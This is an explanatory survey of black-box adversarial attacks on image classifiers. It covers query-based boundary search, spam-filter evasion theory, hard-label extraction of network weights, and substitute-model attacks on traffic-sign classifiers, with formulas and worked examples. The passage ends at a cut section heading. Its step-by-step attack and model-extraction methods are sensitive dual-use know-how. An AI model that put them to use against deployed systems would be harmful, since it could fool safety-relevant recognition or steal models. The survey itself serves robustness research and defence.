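# Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers: Probing Decisions to Find Inputs That Fool Them

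## What the attacker can see and what counts as success

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". In a black-box attack, someone tries to make the classifier return a wrong label without knowing its structure, the numbers inside it or the pictures it was trained on. The attacker can usually still send it pictures and record the answers. An altered picture that fools the classifier but that a person still recognizes correctly is called an adversarial example.

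Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples for simple spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks, the layered models behind most image classifiers today, but both groups needed full access to the model. Companies that sell image recognition rarely give outsiders that access, so much of the later research studies what an attacker can do without it.

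### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier turns that list into one score per class. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual design, in which the scores are probabilities and the label is the class with the highest one. A model trained for ImageNet, the standard research benchmark, computes 1,000 scores, one for each class.

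Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, uses the margin, which is essentially the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero at the boundary. An attack is a search for a picture close to the original whose margin is negative.

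The surprise is how close such pictures are. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Write *x* for the picture, *w* for the weights and *η* for the change the attacker makes. The new score is

*w*·(*x* + *η*) = *w*·*x* + *w*·*η*

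If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With *n* values and weights of average magnitude *m*, this moves the score by ε*mn*. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of values in the picture.

Suppose, for example, that ε is 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and that every weight has size 0.01. Changing one pixel value by ε then shifts the score by about 0.00004. Changing all 150,528 values so that their effects add up shifts it by 5.9, which in a standard two-class model is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. If the attacker chooses each direction at random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. The attacker therefore needs some information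 about which way to change the values.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. For a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the calculated change at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In their best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 per value took an ImageNet network from 57.7% confidence in "panda" to 99.3% confidence in "gibbon", though the two pictures look identical. Linearity may not be the full explanation. NIST mentions another possibility, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

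### Levels of access

Suppose an attacker slightly changes a photograph of a stop sign. The system's output determines what the attacker learns. The scores below are invented.

| Access | Original photograph | After a slight change |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Every weight, every score, and the effect of each pixel on each score | The same, computed at home |
| All scores | stop 0.90, yield 0.06, speed limit 0.03, other 0.01 | stop 0.87, yield 0.09, speed limit 0.03, other 0.01 |
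| Top score only | stop 0.90 | stop 0.87 |
| Label only | stop | stop |
| No queries | nothing | nothing |

With full (white-box) access, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once. An attacker with score access has to estimate the gradient from many small trial changes. If one of them lowers the score for "stop" from 0.90 to 0.87, that change helped. With label-only access, the same trial reveals nothing, because the label is "stop" both times. Labels reveal the direction only where they change, so a label-only attacker has to work at the decision boundary. An attacker who can't query the target model at all must build the adversarial example on another model, called a substitute, and hope that it also fools the target.

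In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) gave Google Cloud Vision as an example of a service that returned scores for only a few top classes, and Google Photos as one that attached labels without scores. They tested how such limits affect an attack on one ImageNet model, with ε = 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. With all scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, and the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The label-only attack needed so many because it estimated a score by sending many noisy copies of each picture and recording how often the target label survived. Later label-only methods need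 far fewer queries, so the 2.7 million figure applies only to the 2018 method.

More information should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls score-based attacks generally stronger than label-only ones, but there are exceptions. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted a leading score-based attack to the case where only the top score is visible, and a label-only attack mostly beat it. This is probably because few researchers have worked on attacks that use partial scores. The review found only one earlier attack designed for them, though many commercial services return only partial scores.

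The same review points out that the phrase "black-box" often leaves unclear how much data the attacker is assumed to have. Many of the attacks, especially those that send no queries, rely on pictures like the target's training data or on a model that someone else trained on such pictures. Suya and colleagues think a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of loosely similar pictures, and they found almost no work on that case. NIST uses "gray-box" for an attacker with partial inside knowledge, but papers do not apply the term consistently. Two success rates labeled "black-box" can therefore rest on different assumptions about what the attacker starts with.

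### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker who sends queries might be after the position of the decision boundary, general facts about the model, or the weights themselves.

The attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the model's weights. Using queries to do this, or to build a working copy of the model, is called model extraction. The attacker can't query every possible input, because even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^1888 forms.

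General facts include the type of architecture and the training method. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes a way to infer them. The researchers trained many models with known details, then trained another model to guess those details from a classifier's answers to queries. They also found that knowing these details made the target easier to fool. A later paper, *DREAM* (2024), points out that this method needs the target's own training data, which outsiders can rarely get, and tries to use other data with some of the same labels instead.

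Fooling the model requires neither of these, only one picture that is near the starting picture but on the wrong side of the boundary, and an approximate idea of the direction is enough to find it. In the linear example, an attacker who guesses the sign of only 60% of the weights correctly still moves the score by about 1.2, compared with 5.9 with perfect knowledge and 0.015 with none. Allowing a change of five brightness steps instead of one brings the effect back to 5.9. Papernot and colleagues relied on this tolerance in their 2016 attack, which trained a substitute to approximate the target's boundaries rather than to match its accuracy. They found that the number, type and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little impact. For defenders, this means that keeping the architecture and weights secret does not by itself keep the boundary secret.

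### Measuring success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "yield sign" for a picture of a stop sign, which is much harder. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested label-only attacks on an ImageNet model in *GuidedRay*, with at most 5,000 queries per image. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 93.9% of images with changes limited to ε = 0.03. The targeted version succeeded on only 40.2%, even though they raised the limit to ε = 0.2 and gave it a sample picture of the wanted class. With 30 sample pictures, it reached 77.4%. An older method, RayS, which starts without a sample picture, scored 93.4% on the untargeted task and 0% on the targeted one.

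The ε in these results is a limit on perturbation size, the distance between the altered picture and the original. Researchers mostly use two measures of this distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a picture with just four values, changing each by 0.03 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Changing only one value, by 0.06, gives the same L2 distance but an L-infinity distance of 0.06. The two measures can differ much more in a full-size picture. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of about 11.6, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1 but the largest possible L-infinity distance. A result under one measure therefore does not convert into a result under the other.

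Without a limit on how much the image can change, an attacker could always succeed by swapping the stop sign for a photograph of a yield sign. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start from a picture that the model already labels as they want, move it closer to the original, and report how small the distance gets. Other researchers set a maximum distance in advance and count how many attacks succeed within it.

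Neither approach checks what a person would see. The formal definition that Yuan and colleagues use requires the wanted label and a change within ε. The claim that people still recognise the picture is an assumption about small values of ε. This assumption is reasonable at 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. At 0.2, each pixel value can change by up to 51 steps, which may be easy to see.

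The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make, and a success rate means little without it. Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack on ImageNet succeeded on 24.6% of images within 1,000 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000. They also report a median of about 645 queries, but that excludes the roughly 60% of attempts that failed. Queries take time and can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues quoted a commercial price in 2018 of $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, using 2.7 million queries to attack one picture would cost about $6,500.

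Attacks that go through another model are usually measured by their transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on one model that a second model also gets wrong. The rate depends on which of the two models the examples were made on. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one they had trained to resist attack, the resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the resistant one. A high rate between two models does not guarantee success against a third, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to known black-box attacks in general. Comparing rates across papers is also risky, because the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026) found no standard benchmark for transfer attacks and proposed one.

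### Classifiers and detectors

All of these measures assume that the picture is already cropped around the object. A classifier then has to pick a label, and the attacker only has to change that label. A detector receives a whole scene and must also find the object. It typically examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes, scores each one, and can report that no object is present.

This gives the attacker two new aims. A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, and an appearing attack makes something else register as a sign. It also makes the attacker's work harder. According to NIST, the attacker has to defeat the classification in multiple boxes at different scales, and if the object is physical, the pattern also has to keep working through changes in distance, angle and light. A car has to find signs as well as read them, so an attack's success rate on cropped pictures of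 signs does not show how often it would fool the car.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical result applies more widely than any experiment because it holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions are usually the problem. The ε*mn* formula is exact for a linear classifier but only a guide for a deep network, where researchers have to measure the actual value.

Most of the numbers in this field come from controlled experiments, where the researchers own the target model and can change one thing at a time and repeat the attack on a thousand images. These experiments also favor the attacker, who can submit exact pixel values, normally starts from images the model classifies correctly, and sends queries that no one is monitoring. Tests on live commercial services remove some of these advantages because the model really is unknown and the provider sets the price and rate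 of queries. But the researchers can't explain why an attack failed, and the provider can replace the model the next day.

Tests with printed signs and stickers can show that an altered pattern still fools a model when a camera captures it at a distance and in daylight. If the model is a research model, the results don't show whether the attack would work on any vehicle on sale. Tests on production cars show this for the car models and software versions tested, but the samples are small, and the researchers have to infer from outside the system why an attack failed.

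Only incident records are evidence of whether criminals or vandals use these methods, which is why NIST separates researchers' demonstrations from attacks in the wild. But a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because a misclassified image looks much the same whether or not someone caused the error, and victims don't report attacks they haven't noticed.

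## Theory: how much labels alone reveal

With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information. An attacker who sees only labels therefore learns the most from queries whose two possible answers are equally likely, as they are for every query in a binary search.

An attacker can start with one picture that the target model labels "stop sign" and another that it labels "yield sign". If the first fades gradually into the second, the label must change somewhere along the way. The attacker queries the halfway blend. If the model still labels it "stop sign", the second half of the fade contains a change, and otherwise the first half does. The attacker then repeats the test on that half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a change to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the two pictures, and twenty to within about a millionth.

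The number of queries needed does not depend on the number of pixels or on how the model works inside. But the search finds only one crossing, even if the label changes several times along the line, and a much closer crossing may lie in another direction.

### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. The target returns "positive" when 3*a* + 4*b* > 2.5 and "negative" otherwise. The attacker knows the rule is linear but not the three numbers in it.

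The picture (0, 0) is negative, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both positive. Binary searches along the two axes find crossings at *a* = 0.833 and *b* = 0.625. The weighted sum equals the threshold at both points, so the weight of *a* times 0.833 equals the weight of *b* times 0.625. The weight of *a* is therefore 0.625/0.833, or 3/4, of the weight of *b*. Ten queries per axis give a ratio of about 0.7504, compared with the true value of 0.75.

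An attacker cannot learn the scale of the weights from the labels. The rules 3*a* + 4*b* > 2.5 and 6*a* + 8*b* > 5, for example, agree on the label of every picture, so the attacker can pick any convenient scale.

Now the attacker wants to make the negative picture (0.2, 0.2) positive with the smallest possible L2 change. Its weighted sum is 1.4, which is 1.1 short of the threshold. The shortest route to the boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. The distance is 1.1/5 = 0.22, and the route ends at

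(0.2 + 0.22 × 3/5, 0.2 + 0.22 × 4/5) = (0.332, 0.376).

This point is exactly on the boundary, so the attacker moves very slightly past it. Under the L-infinity measure, the best change is instead to raise both values by 1.1/7, or about 0.157.

The two searches took about twenty queries. Since the boundary is the same straight line everywhere, the attacker can now alter any other picture without sending another query.

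### Learning just enough to evade

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Their example was a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while changing the ideal sales pitch as little as possible, as measured by a cost function that weights each change. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send test messages. The message the spammer finds must minimize the cost function or come within some factor of the minimum.

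They called a type of classifier learnable if the attacker can always do this with a polynomial number of queries, meaning the number grows like a fixed power of the number of features, such as its square, rather than like 2 to the number of features. The attacker does not have to reproduce the classifier's behavior anywhere else.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. Their algorithm is a general form of the two-pixel example:

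1. Start from the blocked example and change its features, one at a time, to the values in the example that gets through. When the label flips, the feature that changed last must have a nonzero weight.
2. Use binary search on that feature to bring the example very close to the boundary, then move it a known distance away.
3. Search along every other feature to see how large a change brings the example back across. This gives each weight relative to the first.

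Their cost function multiplies the size of each feature's change by that feature's unit cost and adds up the results. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. In the two-pixel example with equal unit costs, that means raising *b* by 0.275, since raising *a* instead would take 0.367.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, are harder because there is no halfway point to query. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also proved that, if all changes count equally, the attacker can always find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from the message that gets through and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still lets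 the message pass. If some other evasion needed fewer than half as many changes, its best change would do more than the two weakest current changes combined, so a replacement would still be possible. An attacker can therefore evade a classifier efficiently even when learning everything about it is impractical.

Lowd and Meek tried the algorithm on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could add or remove any of 1,000 common words, the median attack took 25,000 queries on one filter and 10,000 on the other. With 23,000 dictionary words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the evasions changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude runs that failed at the first step because the algorithm never found a feature that flipped the label. Those failures made up 16.3%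 of runs on one filter and 27.6% on the other.

### More pixels and curved boundaries

Measuring a linear classifier takes one search per pixel value. At ten queries per search, a 32-by-32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, needs about 31,000 queries, and a 224-by-224 picture needs about 1.5 million. The attacker would only have to measure the classifier once.

If the boundary is curved, measuring its direction once is not enough. Suppose the two-pixel target returns "positive" when *a*² + *b*² > 0.5. The searches along the axes now find crossings at 0.707 on both. An attacker who assumes a straight boundary would draw the line *a* + *b* = 0.707 and change (0.2, 0.2) to (0.354, 0.354). But the sum of squares there is only 0.25, so the label is still "negative". The nearest real crossing is (0.5, 0.5), almost twice as far from (0.2, 0.2). To find it, the attacker has to search further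 along the diagonal and then measure the boundary's direction again at the new point. On a neural network, each measurement is accurate only near the point where it was made, so the attacker may need many of them for a single picture.

Practical attacks therefore estimate the direction from a sample of random trial changes, which takes fewer queries but is less accurate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the loss. If a picture has *d* values and the attacker tries *q* random directions, the estimate captures on average a share

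(1/*d*) × (2(*q* − 1)/π + 1)

of the squared length of the true gradient. With 200 directions, this is about 4% for a picture with 3,072 values but less than 0.1% for one with 150,528.

Xu and colleagues also proved that their attack converges to the smallest possible change at a rate of 1/*T*², where *T* is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the upper bound on the remaining gap to a quarter. The proof assumes that the distance to the boundary varies smoothly with direction, which is at best approximately true for the many networks whose boundaries have corners.

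Guessing the whole direction at once is far less efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who decides at random whether to raise or lower each value in the picture. It measures a guess by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at right angles. In its example, about 15 trillion guesses guarantee a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 on a picture with 3,072 values. That is probably many more than necessary, since a rough calculation that treats the cosines as normally distributed gives about 50 million. Either way, the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the rough calculation gives more than 10^300 for a 224-by-224 picture.

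Real attacks can avoid this by testing whole blocks of pixels at a time, because neighboring pixels often need to change in the same direction. The attacker also doesn't need to get every direction right. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the right sign for the most influential 20–30% of values was enough to fool models on more than 70% of pictures.

No attack can reliably evade every possible classifier with few queries. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter with yes-or-no features that lets through only two messages. An attacker who has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying exponentially many possibilities. Later work extended their guarantee for linear classifiers, in approximate form, to classifiers in which one class fills a convex region (one without dents), but a neural network's classes need not be convex.

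### Recovering the weights of a network

The corners in a network's decision boundary can also reveal its weights. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The neuron is on and outputs the result if it is positive, and is off and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear function. The decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches.

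To see how this helps an attacker, suppose a network computes *s* = *b* + max(0, *a* − 0.5) from two pixels. It returns "dark" if *s* is below 0.2, "medium" if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and "bright" if it is above 0.6. The max term is a ReLU neuron that switches on when *a* passes 0.5. Where *a* is below 0.5, the boundary between "medium" and "bright" is the horizontal line *b* = 0.6. Where *a* is above 0.5, the boundary slopes down along *b* = 1.1 − *a*. An attacker who follows it finds the bend at (0.5, 0.6). The boundary between "dark" and "medium" has a similar bend at (0.5, 0.2). The line through the two bends is *a* = 0.5, which is where the neuron switches. The attacker now knows that the neuron does not depend on *b* and that its threshold is *a* = 0.5, but not yet whether the neuron is on above or below it.

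Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed how to do this for networks with many layers:

1. Use binary search to find a point on the boundary, then follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend. To do this, step slightly off the boundary by changing one input value, then search along a second value for the way back. The two step sizes give the ratio of two components of the direction. Repeat for all the other values.
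3. Work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and combine them to get its weights, up to scale and sign.
4. Find the sign by following the boundary away from the bend in both directions. On the side where the neuron is on, its output also changes, which tends to make neurons in later layers switch sooner. The next bend is therefore usually closer on that side. A single comparison is unreliable, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.
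5. Once a whole layer is known, treat its outputs as the inputs to the next layer and start again.

The best earlier label-only attack had to try every combination of signs and had been demonstrated on networks with at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues argued that their method runs in polynomial time. They tested it on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights and biases, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

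This tested the method's parts rather than a complete attack. The researchers computed the boundary's direction from the network's own weights instead of measuring it with queries. They assumed all earlier layers were known perfectly, and they left out the time to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimated at weeks.

The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and that every neuron is a ReLU connected to all the outputs of the previous layer. The attacker must be able to submit any real numbers as input, and the model must compute with high precision. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per value, so a binary search along a single value ends after eight queries, far short of the precision the method needs. Researchers are working on some of these limits. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic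 Setting* (2026), for instance, studies convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

### Is it really polynomial?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in the argument. The attack can find a neuron only if the neuron is on for some of the inputs the attacker tries and off for others. In 20-layer networks they trained on pictures of digits and clothing, some neurons were almost always on, and the chance of seeing the most extreme ones switch off fell exponentially with depth. Missing even one of these neurons causes errors in later layers, and collecting more bends does not remove these errors. The number of queries needed can therefore grow exponentially with depth.

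They solve this by leaving such a neuron for later and working out its effect from bends in the next layer. The copy may have different weights from the original, but it returns the same labels as long as the neuron stays on.

Two papers from 2026 carried out much more of the attack with labels alone. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to sort 2,000 bends to about a minute, from the 847 hours they estimated for the earlier method. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the picture, so bends from different positions help to reveal the same weights.

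Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to recover whole trained networks from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a complete run to their own paper, but on an artificial network whose specially built weights made the signs easy to find. Ito and colleagues' main advance was a way to find the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without new queries. In a separate test on a larger network, with the other information supplied exactly, their method got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the earlier method got 337 right from the same bends.

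| Study | Network | What the researchers recovered | Queries | Inside information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons | All weights, one layer at a time | No full count | Boundary directions, earlier layers |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Convolutional layers only | 2.1 billion | None |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except those almost never on | 5.3 billion | None |
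| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except those almost never on | 106 billion | None |

The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered are tiny, with about 14,000 weights and biases each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures. Nearly all the queries went into finding and measuring bends, at about 265,000 per bend. The four-layer networks took 20,000 bends and the six-layer ones 400,000. At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, copying a four-layer network would cost about $13 million.

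These query counts could be much lower. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so any method would need at least 70,000 queries to recover about 14,000 numbers to the precision that Ito and colleagues achieved, roughly 17 bits each. Their attack used 5.3 billion, so the current count reflects today's methods more than any known limit on what labels can reveal.

### From theorems to deployed models

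All these results describe how much effort an attacker needs under stated assumptions. They don't predict whether an attack on a large deployed model will succeed.

One reason is that an attack guaranteed to find nearly the smallest change may still find a large one. In the two-pixel example, the smallest change was 0.22, which anyone would notice. Researchers have to measure a real model to learn whether its boundaries are close enough to ordinary pictures for a change to go unseen.

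The theorems also assume a target that always gives the same answer to the same query. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the answers are noisy, or when the owner keeps retraining the classifier so that earlier measurements no longer apply.

Even when recovering a model's weights takes many queries, fooling it can take far fewer. Yuan and colleagues' untargeted attack usually succeeded within 5,000 queries per picture, while Ito and colleagues needed about a million times as many to copy a network of 74 neurons.

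## Experiments that train a copy of the target

An attacker who accepts an approximate copy of the target can use thousands of queries instead of the billions that Ito and colleagues needed. The attacker trains this copy, called the substitute, on the target's answers. Images that fool the substitute are then easy to calculate, and many also fool the target.

Papernot and colleagues showed that training a copy of the target can work with only the target's labels and a small set of real pictures. Earlier versions of the idea required attackers to have their own large labeled training set.

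### Training the substitute

The attack has five steps:

1. Collect some seed pictures of the kind the target handles, such as ten of each digit for a digit classifier.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. A convolutional network is the natural choice for pictures.
3. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on all the pictures and labels collected so far.
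5. Make a new picture from each existing one by moving every pixel value a small fixed step up or down, in a direction calculated from the substitute. Return to step 3 with the new pictures.

Written as a formula, step 5 is

*S*(ρ + 1) = { *x* + λ · sgn( *J*(*x*)[*O*(*x*)] ) for every *x* in *S*(ρ) } ∪ *S*(ρ)

*S*(ρ) is the set of pictures in round ρ, and *O*(*x*) is the target's label for picture *x*. *J* is the substitute's Jacobian, a table of how much each class's score changes when each pixel value changes. The attacker takes the row for the label *O*(*x*), keeps only the signs of its entries, and multiplies them by the step size λ, usually 0.1. The last part of the formula keeps the old pictures in the set.

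Suppose a picture has two pixel values, (0.5, 0.5), and the target labels it "stop sign". In the substitute, the score for "stop sign" goes up with the first value and down with the second. The signs are therefore +1 and −1, and a step of 0.1 gives the new picture (0.6, 0.4). If the target labels it "yield sign", the substitute probably has the boundary in the wrong place, and the next round of training can correct it. The aim is to query the target where the substitute's scores are changing, because labels there give the most information about the boundary.

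As printed, the formula moves a picture toward a higher score for its current label. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, and Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, later re-ran the attack with the step reversed, so that the picture moves toward the point where the substitute's predicted label should change. They therefore tested a close variant of the printed attack.

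The seeds do not have to come from the target's training data. Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. For one attack on MetaMind, they drew the seed digits by hand on a laptop trackpad.

### Why random noise fails

Papernot and colleagues tried a simpler method, sending the target random pictures made of Gaussian noise, but the substitutes did not learn. The researchers thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the pictures the target was built for.

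Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, sent 600,000 pictures of random black and white pixels to a network that recognizes clothing. The network's top answer was "sneaker" for only 12 of them, so an attacker who saw only labels would have had 12 examples from which to learn that class.

Roberts and colleagues successfully used noise to train a copy of a classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The copy classified 95.9% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the original. But they saw all ten scores for each query and already knew the architecture. The same method failed on pictures of letters, where the copy's accuracy was 10.5%, about the same as guessing. The target had classified the noise fairly evenly across the letters, so missing classes cannot be the only difficulty.

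The kind of noise also mattered. With about a tenth as many queries, a copy trained on noise whose pixels were drawn independently from a uniform range of greys reached 11.7% accuracy on MNIST. A copy trained on noise in which neighboring pixels tend to match, as they do in real pictures, reached 98.0%.

### Crafting the adversarial examples

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can use any white-box method on it. Papernot and colleagues mainly used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced. The change to the picture is

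*δ* = ε · sgn( ∇ₓ *c*(*F*, *x*, *y*) )

*F* is the substitute, *y* is the correct label, and the cost *c* grows as the substitute's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*c* gives the effect of each pixel value on that cost. As in the linear example, every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the cost. If the gradient for two pixels is (0.8, −0.1) and ε is 0.3, the change is (+0.3, −0.3), because only the sign of each gradient component matters.

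Once the attacker has trained the substitute, this calculation uses no further queries, however many pictures the attacker alters. By contrast, a boundary search like that of Yuan and colleagues may use thousands of queries on each picture.

### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set of pictures, so ρ rounds starting from *n* seeds require *n* · 2^ρ queries in total. With 100 seeds, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten.

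To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that each has an equal chance. They let the set double for the first three rounds. In every later round they drew 400 pictures and made new versions of only those. Ten rounds then cost

100 · 2³ + 400 · (10 − 3) = 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, this reduces the bill from about $246 to less than $9.

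A second refinement was to reverse the sign of λ every few rounds. Otherwise, after several steps in the same direction, many pixel values reach the limits of black or white, and the new pictures add little. Reversing the sign also makes some steps head toward the boundary, which the printed formula with a positive λ does not do.

After nine rounds against a neural network trained on MNIST, the original method gave a substitute that matched 78.0% of the target's labels on test pictures. Reversing λ raised this to 89.3%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.9%, still above the original method, and, by the formulas above, cut the number of queries from 51,200 to 3,200. Decision trees were harder to imitate. Even with λ reversed, the substitute matched only 61.1% of a decision tree's labels, probably because a tree's output changes abruptly.

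Most of the learning happens early. When Moshruba and Parsa ran the attack on an MNIST network, the substitute agreed with the target on 72% of test pictures after the 100 seeds, 90% after 800 queries and 96% after 102,400.

These counts assume that the target always gives the same answer to the same picture. Moshruba and Parsa also attacked a spiking neural network that converts each picture into random pulses, so its label for the same picture can vary between queries. Targeted examples fooled it 1.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary network. Sending each picture five times and keeping the most common label raised the rate to 12.0%. The budget stayed at 102,400 queries, so the attacker used a fifth as many different pictures.

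### The traffic sign experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on their own traffic sign classifier. They trained this target on 35,000 photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which covers 43 types of sign. The photographs were all resized to 32 by 32 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues took seeds from the benchmark's test set and trained three substitutes for six rounds each. Two substitutes started from 1,000 seeds and reached 71.4% accuracy. The third started from 500 and reached 60.1%. At least 98.98% of the adversarial examples fooled the substitute used to make them. At ε = 0.3, between 64.2% and 69.0% also fooled the target. Examples made with the least accurate substitute fooled the target at least as often as the others, so the researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer were not strongly related.

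The attack needed few real pictures but many queries. Doubling 1,000 seeds six times takes 64,000 queries, almost twice the number of pictures in the target's training set. The transfer rate counts every altered picture that the target misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the change.

GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken as a car approached it. Juuti and colleagues say that Papernot and colleagues did not keep the signs in the seed set separate from those used for testing. A substitute could then score well partly because it was trained on other photographs of the test signs.

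They repeated the attack with 430 seeds, about 110,000 queries and different signs in each set. Agreement with the target fell to 16.9%, partly because a stricter measure gave rare signs as much weight as common ones. The copy was still useful to an attacker, since 41.1% of the targeted examples made on it produced the wanted label.

Juuti and colleagues then tried two other ways of making the query images. One took several small steps toward a randomly chosen class. The other shifted each colour channel up or down at random, without using the gradient.

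| Query pictures (GTSRB, about 110,000 queries) | Agreement with target | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Papernot and colleagues | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Steps toward random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |

The copy that agreed most often with the target was the worst for targeted attacks. Random colour shifts probably help the copy handle differences in lighting between photographs, but they reveal little about which class lies across a nearby boundary.

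For untargeted attacks, the extra queries made little difference. With only five seeds per class and no further queries, Juuti and colleagues already reached a transfer rate of 91% on GTSRB. They allowed changes of up to 64/255, which were large enough that even a rough copy could be used to make the target return some wrong label.

### Which choices matter

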